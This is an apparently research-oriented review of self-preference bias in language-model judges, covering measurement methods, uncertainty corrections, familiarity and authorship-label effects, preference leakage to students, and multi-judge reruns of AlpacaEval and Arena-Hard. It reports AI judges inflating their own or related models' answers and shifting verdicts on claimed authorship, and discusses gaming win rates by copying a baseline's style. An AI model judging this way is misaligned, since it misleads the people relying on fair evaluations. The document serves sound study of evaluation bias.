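Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses a panel of models. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers, and their majority verdict serves as the gold judgment. The bias is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's win rate for the same answers. With δ for the quality gap, b for the judge's favour and σ for the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities, the formula is:

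bias = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

This is the offset from the theory section, for a judge with a sharpness of 1 and measured in win-rate points.

On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore looks biased towards itself if Llama is the standard, and against itself if the panel is. Random error alone is about two points at this sample size, so neither difference is convincing.

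The panel's accuracy is also uncertain. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel gave the stronger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%. These rates are close because most of the disagreements cancelled out; the panel and people agreed on only 74 pairs. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about five points, which is more than most of the biases the paper reports for larger models.

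Win-rate points can also hide how similar two judges are. Both Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, judged their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's:

| Judge | Own verdict | Panel's verdict | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 | 0.09 |

The first bias is more than four times the second in points, but almost equal to it in log-odds.

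### Poor judging that looks like self-preference

The largest bias in *Beyond the Surface* is that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the weakest judges, which gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did. But a judge that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives such a weak model only 8%, the random judge would appear to have a bias of 42 points even though it doesn't favour its own answers.

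Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge preferred its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference:

self-preference = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

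Both terms use the same judge and reference, so the judge's general uncertainty about a hard prompt cancels out. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this correction, including *Beyond the Surface* and work by Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the correction attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative.

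The results for different sizes of Qwen2.5 show why studies disagree about whether larger models are more biased:

| Size (parameters) | Chen and colleagues: harmful rate, mathematics | *Beyond the Surface*: points above panel, AlpacaEval | Roytburg and colleagues: before correction, AlpacaEval | Roytburg and colleagues: after correction, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | – | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
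| 1.5B | – | – | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 57.5% | – | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 56.9% | – | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 59.5% | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 71.0% | – | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| 72B | 86.2% | −2.2 | – | – |

The smallest model picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about what chance would produce. Larger models make fewer bad choices overall, so the uncorrected figures fall, but a larger share of the bad choices that remain are specific to the judge's own answers. The 32B model preferred its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time and other models' about 10.4% of the time, a difference of roughly 0.9 in log-odds, compared with about 0.2 for the 7B model.

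Part of this rise may reflect quality. On AlpacaEval, the correction matches answers only by whether they lost to the reference, not by how badly they lost. A large model's losing answers are probably closer in quality to the reference than those of the weaker models that replace it, so a fair judge would also prefer them more often.

The same distinction explains conflicting results about reasoning. When Chen and colleagues let judges reason before giving a verdict, the harmful rate in mathematics fell from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. After correcting for uncertainty, however, Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Reasoning probably helps a judge spot wrong answers, including its own. Asking the judge to explain its verdict, as Arena-Hard does, may therefore make the benchmark more accurate without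 removing the judge's preference for the baseline.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on five criteria. If two answers to a prompt had average scores within 0.25 of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is the difference between two shares:

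β = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of pairs between other models in which it picks a designated answer both times

The second share corrects for indecision, since a judge that changes its mind when the order changes will rarely pick any answer twice.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the designated answers, so its β was +0.307. At the other extreme, the corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19.3% and 42.2%, giving a β of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The researchers found no clear relationship between β and the quality of a model's answers. Even two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed, with a β of +0.024 for the March 2025 version and +0.226 for V3.2.

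These figures can be converted into win rates if we count a split verdict as half a win and assume that a judge is as consistent about its own answers as about other models'. β is then the win rate's distance from 50%. Against equally good answers, LongCat would give itself a win rate of 80.7%, a self-preference of 1.4 in log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would give itself 27.1%, or −1.0 in log-odds.

The pairs are less equal in quality than the 0.25 threshold suggests. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the threshold. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automated labels for 79.8% of pairs.

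Some of the negative results are also weak evidence about self-preference. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking identified the better answer only 55% and 51% of the time, even when the quality gap was large. Both are reasoning models, and the prompt asked for a single letter, so the reply format may have prevented them from judging properly.

### One answer, many judges

Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 Arena-Hard prompts and then judge every pair of answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. They converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, chess-style scores in which the gap between two players predicts the result. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did on average, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. On a second set of 100 prompts, these differences ranged from −21% to +56%.

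The percentages mean little because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. A 100-point gap predicts the same win rate at any rating, but it is 10% of a rating of 1,000 and 5% of a rating of 2,000.

The signs are also hard to interpret. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones gives every model a similar rating, so it rates weak models too high and strong ones too low. If the judge is itself a weak model, it will appear to favour itself. GLM-4-Flash may be an example. On the second set of prompts, its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the average of all the judges, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o.

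Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used a similar design with newer models. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

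All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average hardly changed (1.26 places) when the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the prompt.

Ranks can be converted into win rates, since an answer ranked third out of eight has beaten five of its seven rivals. The table shows the win rate calculated this way for each model from the other judges' rankings. The last column compares the 0 to 5 scores that the judges gave alongside their rankings.

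| Model | Win rate from itself | Win rate from other judges | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds | Own score minus others' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 | 2.2 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 | 2.2 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 17.7 | 0.8 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 | 3.3 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 10.4 | 0.6 | +0.64 |
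| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 9.7 | 0.4 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 9.3 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 has the fourth-largest bias in points but the largest in log-odds. Near 100%, a few verdicts can change the log-odds figure a lot, and the figure may partly reflect a more discerning judge rather than a more biased one.

The design slightly exaggerates the bias because when the other judges move their own answers up, they push everyone else's down. If all eight judges moved their own answers up by the same amount, the true shift would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22. A more serious limitation is that the doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the only standard of quality is the opinion of the other models.

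The same eight models also took the doctor's role in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for the single questions, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. The results for Qwen 3.5 122B show why it helps to keep the answer fixed. The win rate it gave itself fell from 72.6% after two turns to 29.9% after eight, mostly because its consultations had become worse than its rivals', but its rank bias changed much less, from 0.62 to 0.41.

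*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without using any text the models had written. Ten models each chose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story ingredients, 30 times over, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on average, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores. In a regression that controlled for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

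Judges differed widely around this average. When the researchers let self-preference vary by judge, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. The result is also based on single scores for lists of ingredients, so it does not contradict the evidence from written answers. It suggests that much of the preference in those studies may depend on how the answers are written.

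### Why the signs disagree

Nine of the 20 judges that Yang and colleagues tested favoured other models' answers, but none of the eight that Ansari and colleagues tested did. The two studies tested different models, but their methods could also explain the contrast. Suppose a model writes shorter answers than its rivals, and every judge prefers the longer answer when comparing two side by side but cares less about length when scoring one at a time. GPT-5 and Gemini would then rate the model's short answers as equal to longer ones, while the model itself would reject them in direct comparisons. Yang and colleagues would record a bias against its own answers, but Ansari and colleagues would record none, because the other judges would also have ranked the short answers low.

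The second term in β does not correct for this, because in pairs between other models the designated answer is as likely to be longer as shorter, so the judge's preference for longer answers averages out. Having several other models judge the same equal-quality pairs would show how much of each β is specific to the judge.

A judge can also appear to favour itself in rankings but not in scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give every model low scores and still rank itself first. Rankings are more relevant to pairwise benchmarks, which depend on which answer the judge puts first.

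### When the judge's answer is always the opponent

The medical results come closest to showing what happens when the judge is also the baseline. If GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles, the other seven models would have an average win rate of 10.5%. The other judges would give them 52.5%. This setup differs from a real benchmark only in that Sol ranked eight answers at once instead of comparing them in pairs.

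With Claude Opus 5 as both judge and baseline, the challengers' average win rate would be 0.6%, compared with 14.5% from the other judges. Over 620 questions and seven challengers, that is about 26 wins in total instead of about 630. A large self-preference can therefore make a ranking unreliable even if the judge favours no challenger over another, because 26 wins are too few to separate seven models.

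If we accept GPT-5 and Gemini's scores as the standard of quality, the estimates from Yang and colleagues also apply when the judge is also the baseline. A challenger exactly as good as the baseline would win about 19% of the time with LongCat-Flash-Chat as judge and baseline, and about 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overlap raises challengers' win rates, so a win rate above 50% no longer shows that a challenger is better than the baseline.

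Harmful rates do not convert directly into changes in win rate, because they cover only the prompts where the challenger's answer is better. Suppose the challenger's answer is better on 30% of prompts, and the judge wrongly prefers its own answer on 40% of those. The challenger loses 12 percentage points. But if the judge also wrongly rejects its own answer on 10% of the other prompts, the challenger gains 7 points, so its win rate falls only from 30% to 25%. Part of that fall may come from ordinary errors that the judge would make with any baseline. Elo percentages and differences in single scores are even harder to convert.

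Most of these experiments also average over the judge's opponents, so they can estimate how much using the judge as the baseline shifts the challengers' scores as a group, but not whether the judge favours one challenger over another. A change in the challengers' order usually comes from that kind of favouritism.

These studies don't show whether GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0, favours or penalises its own answers. The most similar models they tested are the original GPT-4, which rated itself more highly than people did, and GPT-4o, which rated itself lower than other models did. Self-preference also varies too much between judges for an average to be a useful estimate. GPT-4 Turbo gave Claude 3 Opus a win rate of 29.0%. A neutral judge would have given Claude 3 Opus about 63% if GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference were as strong as LongCat's, and about 13% if it were as negative as Claude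 Sonnet 4.5's.

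## Experiments on causes: familiar text, recognised authorship and related models

The reason a judge favours its own answers determines which challengers the overlap hurts. If GPT-4 Turbo favoured answers because it recognised them as its own, only the baseline would benefit, and every challenger would be at the same disadvantage. If it favoured any text that resembles its own, challengers that write like GPT-4 Turbo would also benefit, and could rank above better models that write differently.

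### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity because it generated them by picking tokens to which it gave high probability. A judge that rated low-perplexity text more highly would therefore favour its own answers even without any sign of who wrote them.

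Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour familiar text, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' answers and a human verdict. For each judge, they calculated the perplexity of both answers, which is lower for more familiar text, and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the more familiar answer. Four of the six judges favoured it more strongly than people did.

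The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge would pick its own answer more often than another model's answer with the same perplexity advantage. For the same four judges, authorship made almost no difference. The exceptions were Dolly and StableLM, two weak models whose verdicts were only weakly related to human preferences.

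The experiment could not include GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges by the paper's measure, although it chose its own answers only slightly more often than people did (89.9% against 87.6%). Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, but the data contained no votes on their answers, so Wataoka and colleagues could not repeat the comparison between a model's own text and other text. The results are also correlational. Clear, well-organised answers may be easier to predict, and the analysis does not hold length constant.

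Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern between related models. The judge's perplexity was about 2 on answers from its own family and about 4 on answers from other families. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, the family preference was 0.299 in log-odds. Adding the difference in familiarity reduced it to 0.116. In an otherwise even contest, these estimates correspond to win rates of 57.4% and 52.9% for the related model.

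This 61% reduction does not mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Models from one family may have similar standards for a good answer, which would make them both predict each other's answers more easily and prefer them more often. The researchers also calculated familiarity from only the first 400 characters of each answer. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

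Other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how the judge M-Prometheus-14B compares answers in different languages. The correlation between its preferences and the perplexity difference was only −0.3 to −0.4, so the difference accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge picked an English answer more often against a Chinese answer than against another English one.

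Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant also makes it prefer predictable text. They followed two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their raw versions through each later stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made each family's stories much more familiar to its own final model. But when the judges chose the better story, their estimated preference for the more predictable one never grew by as much as one percentage point.

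With only ten story prompts, growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair remains possible. The raw OLMo-2 model already favoured predictable stories by about 2.3 points, while Zephyr slightly favoured less predictable ones, so small models judging fiction do not all prefer predictable text. Even if a judge's preference for predictable text stayed the same during training, its self-preference could still grow because its own writing becomes more familiar to it.

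If familiarity is the cause, using the judge as the baseline affects both scores and rankings. The baseline's answers are the most familiar to the judge, so most challengers lose points. But challengers whose writing is easy for the judge to predict lose fewer points than those with an unusual style.

### Recognised authorship

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. They asked separately which summary the model had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training.

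The researchers next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose with it, almost linearly across the differently trained versions. The model judges rated the trained models' new summaries no better than the old ones, so higher quality does not explain the result.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. A model trained to answer with the label of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. The researchers also trained control versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. Something more general, such as how confidently a model chooses between two texts, might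 therefore affect both measures.

A more direct approach is to tell the judge who wrote each text, sometimes falsely. The researchers tried this on two news datasets. On one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. On the other, the labels had no clear effect. Llama 2 showed no clear response to the labels on either dataset.

Chae and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version with their lists of story ingredients. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own lists and one by another model. The judge had given the two lists about the same score without being told the author. It then scored both lists three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label attributing the list to another language model.

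The label "your own selection" raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Actual authorship made no detectable difference (0.02 points), and false labels raised scores as much as true ones. All ten judges gave higher scores to lists labelled as their own. Six judges both raised the scores of lists labelled as their own and lowered those of lists labelled as a competitor's, compared with the scores they had given earlier without labels.

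The effect was smaller in a second experiment with full research proposals, which another model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Stated authorship can therefore change a judge's assessment, though not always favourably.

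AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard hide the models' names, so this mechanism can operate only if the judge works out the author from the text. That seems easier when the judge sees two answers side by side, since recognition in the news experiment was weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) similarly found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against a list of requirements. They suggest that comparison helps a judge identify its own answer, but it could equally make differences in style more noticeable.

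Recognition would mostly lower the challengers' scores without changing their order, because the judge wrote only the baseline's answers. It could change the order if the judge mistook some challengers' answers for its own. Since false labels had as much effect as true ones, the judge would probably favour those answers as much as it favours its own.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train small models on a larger model's answers, then use the larger model as a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the small model (the student). Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers. They then compared the students with each other on the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard prompts,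 using the teachers as judges.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%. The paper's preference leakage score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

The two judges' verdicts are 0.75 apart in log-odds. If both judges are equally sharp and favour their own students equally, each favours its own student over the other judge's by about 0.37. That is close to the self-preference of 0.4 in the theory section's examples, but here the preference benefits a challenger instead of the baseline.

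The effect depends on how closely the judge and the student are related and on how the student learned. These are the scores for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Source of the students' training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge itself | 18.4% | 28.7% |
| Answers written by a model that had learned from the judge | 20.7% to 26.3% | 17.8% to 18.3% |
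| Answers written by a close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| Answers written by a more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| No training, only four of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt | −1.1% | −4.2% |

A judge therefore favours a model much more for copying its answers than for learning from its verdicts. This is reassuring for papers that compare preference-training methods, because they often take only verdicts from a larger model. On AlpacaEval, a score of 2.7% means little more than one percentage point on either side of the judges' average. The risk is smaller still if both methods use the same training data.

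Not every teacher favours its own student. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed almost exactly about their two students, with scores between −1.5% and 2.3%. Most of the pairs with a large effect involved Gemini, and a comparison with human verdicts on 100 AlpacaEval questions also suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. This may be because a distinctive style is easier for the student to pick up and for the judge to recognise.

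The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers. When asked to pick their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. A small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Llama scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably detected a difference between the answers but misidentified which one was its student's. A judge can evidently favour a related model without explicitly recognising it.

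Style explains part of the favour. Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive features while trying to preserve the content. Removing style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. For the Llama and Gemini pair, removing either style or formatting lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Changing individual words had less effect for both pairs. These reductions are rough estimates because rewriting can also make answers better or worse.

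This kind of favour can change the order of challengers, because it helps models trained on the judge's answers but not their competitors. The effect on real leaderboards looks small, although the evidence is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on answers from OpenAI models, an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. In a similar check of Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked five OpenAI models zero or one place higher than people did, and four Claude models zero to two places lower. Neither comparison can separate favour from other differences between the benchmarks and human voting.

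### Related families and shared mistakes

Models can also be related without one having learned from the other's answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that can interpret images. Each model captioned 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted the scores for the judges' strictness and the captions' quality. The adjusted scores show whether a judge rated a model's captions higher than the other judges did.

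All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. Some also favoured captions by related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are the cause.

The adjusted scores are better at showing the direction of a preference than its size. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, rating its own captions 3.02 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. That is close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges, but a small difference in points can produce a score that high if the other 11 judges nearly agree. The judges also scored one-sentence captions individually, so the results do not show how often family preference would change the winner of a pairwise comparison.

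*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines similarity in behaviour rather than shared origins. It measures how much two models' mistakes overlap, and finds that judges favour models similar to themselves. One plausible reason is that a judge fails to detect mistakes it would also make, so it does not penalise them.

When the judge is also the baseline, shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the baseline solves 60 of 100 problems. Challenger X solves the same 60 and ten more, while challenger Y solves only those 60. If two answers tie when both are correct or both are wrong, an accurate judge would give X a win rate of 55% and Y 50%.

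When the baseline is also the judge, its own answer is wrong on the ten problems that only X solved, but it may well judge that answer correct. If it prefers its own answer on all ten, X's win rate falls to 45%, below Y's. If it does so on half of them, X and Y tie at 50%. A rate of about half is realistic for some judges. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers in mathematics 50.0% and 53.3% of the time against its two strongest opponents. X loses points because it solves problems that the baseline cannot, while Y loses none.

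### Copying the baseline's style

If a judge likes its own style, a developer could train a challenger to imitate it. This would raise the challenger's win rate, but only up to a point. Suppose the judge's favour depends entirely on how closely an answer resembles its own style. The baseline receives the full favour of 0.4 in log-odds, and a challenger with an unrelated style receives none. A challenger that adopts half of the style receives 0.2:

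| Challenger's quality compared with the baseline | Unrelated style | Half copied | Fully copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 better | 45.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Equal | 40.1% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 worse | 28.9% | 33.2% | 37.8% |

Once the challenger has fully copied the baseline's style, the judge favours both sides equally, so only the difference in quality affects the win rate. Copying alone can therefore move an equally good challenger towards 50% but not past it, and a worse one stays below 50%. If the challenger reproduces the baseline's answers word for word, AlpacaEval gives both sides 0.5 on every prompt.

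Copying the baseline's style can still change the order of the challengers. In the table, a model that is as good as the baseline and copies its style scores 50.0%, while a better model with an unrelated style scores 45.0%. The advantage reverses if the judge marks down its own style, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do in the experiments on equally good answers. An equally good challenger would then score above 50% without copying, and copying the baseline would lower its score.

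A challenger can pass 50% on style alone only if the judge prefers its style to the baseline's. Li, Chiang and colleagues showed that this is possible on Arena-Hard. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%, but the gain disappeared after style control. Llama gained by becoming less like the baseline, since the instruction increased the average length of its answers from 606 to 834 tokens, while the baseline's answers averaged only 423.

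### The judge's own draft

In Arena-Hard, the judge drafts its own answer and then compares both candidates with it, which gives the judge another reason to favour answers that resemble its own. If the baseline is the same model, its stored answer will often share the draft's method, assumptions and errors. A challenger's correct answer may then look wrong because it differs from both. The draft could also make similar text more familiar to the judge, since language models predict text more easily when something like it has already appeared in the conversation.

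An example from the Arena-Hard paper illustrates how a judge's own draft can become its standard for judging other answers. The task was to write a folk tune, and the judge first wrote its own, which it described as having a typical folk structure with repeated sections. It then preferred GPT-4's tune to GPT-3.5's, partly because GPT-3.5's lacked distinct sections of this kind. The judge might have reached the same verdict without a draft, so the example does not prove that the draft affected the verdict.

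In the original Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo writes the draft but the baseline is the older GPT-4-0314, so the draft might help another version of GPT-4 Turbo more than it helps the baseline. The draft would then change the challengers' ranking as well as their scores. If the judge and the baseline were the same model, most challengers would lose points, but those that solve problems the way the judge does would lose fewer.

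The existing experiments do not isolate the effect of the draft. Li, Chiang and colleagues report no results without it, and the shorter prompt in *Behind Aggregate Scores* changes other things besides the draft. The student experiments hint at an effect. Judges usually favoured their own students more on Arena-Hard, which asks for a draft, than on AlpacaEval, which does not. For the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 37.1% on Arena-Hard and 18.6% on AlpacaEval. But the two benchmarks also use different questions, and Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the questions.

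Writing a draft may also make the judge more accurate, as other reasoning does. A fair test would need three versions of the prompt, all with the same judge and the same stored answers: one without a draft, one with the judge's own draft and one with a draft by an unrelated model of similar ability. If the baseline did better with the judge's own draft than with the unrelated model's, the cause would be the draft's resemblance to the baseline and not the extra reasoning.

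## Multi-judge studies: the same answers graded by other models

Benchmarks store their answers as text, so the simplest way to test the effect of using the same model as judge and baseline is to send the same answers to another judge. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers by a constant amount, an equally discriminating judge without that preference should raise every challenger's log-odds by the same amount. In the published comparisons, some scores rise and others fall. Some of this variation is random, because a judge can change many of its verdicts when it is run again.

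### Three judges for AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues tried this in 2024 with five AlpacaEval models. GPT-4 Turbo's answers remained the baseline, while GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large took turns as the judge. Each row gives one judge's scores for the five models:

| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
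| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo scores exactly 50% with all three judges, which indicates that it is the baseline for each. The original caption is misleading because it describes the scores as win rates "against the judge", which would mean a different baseline for each judge. The first row matches the leaderboard's length-controlled win rates, so Claude 3 Opus has 40.4% here and not its raw 29.0%.

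All three judges put the five models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead over them does not depend on its being the judge. But these models are fairly easy to order, since the closest two are 2.5 points apart with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and adjacent models on a crowded leaderboard are often closer than that.

The scores do not fit a constant self-preference. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge raised only Claude 3 Opus's own score. The other three challengers' scores fell, including that of Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either judge and whose log-odds went from −0.72 to −0.93. If the two judges distinguish better answers from worse ones equally well and are equally neutral about Mistral Large, then Claude 3 Opus favoured GPT-4 Turbo's answers by 0.21 log-odds more than GPT-4 Turbo did.

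Claude 3 Opus may separate better answers from worse ones more sharply, which would lower scores that were already below 50%. GPT-4 Turbo may also favour older OpenAI models, which would score lower under any other judge. GPT-4-0613 did drop the most, by 0.52 in log-odds, but GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped by only 0.18, slightly less than Mistral Large.

With Mistral Large as judge, every score moved towards 50%, as it would with a judge that distinguishes less sharply between answers. The log-odds of the two older OpenAI models shrank to 78% and 63% of their values with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. If everything had shrunk to about 70%, Mistral Large's own score would have risen from 32.7% to 37.6%, but it rose to 45.5%. Mistral Large may therefore favour its own answers by about 0.3 in log-odds. However, Claude 3 Opus's score also rose more than this shrinkage predicts, so another possibility is that GPT-4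 Turbo favours OpenAI text and had lowered both models' scores. The double difference could help separate these explanations, but it can't be calculated from this table, which has only one baseline.

Dubois and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. This is a fair reading for these five models, but it remains open whether it holds for models a point or two apart.

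### A second judge for medical answers

In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Kothari and Gupta (2025) trained two versions of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to answer patients' questions about synthetic medical records, and compared their answers with GPT-4's. To check one judge against another, they had both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet judge the pairs without being told which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o gave GPT-4's answers only a few more wins than Claude did.

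The researchers then told GPT-4o which answers came from GPT-4, and the fine-tuned models' win rate fell by 13 points. Claude judged only the unlabelled answers, so the drop could reflect GPT-4's reputation as much as any bias GPT-4o has toward its own model family.

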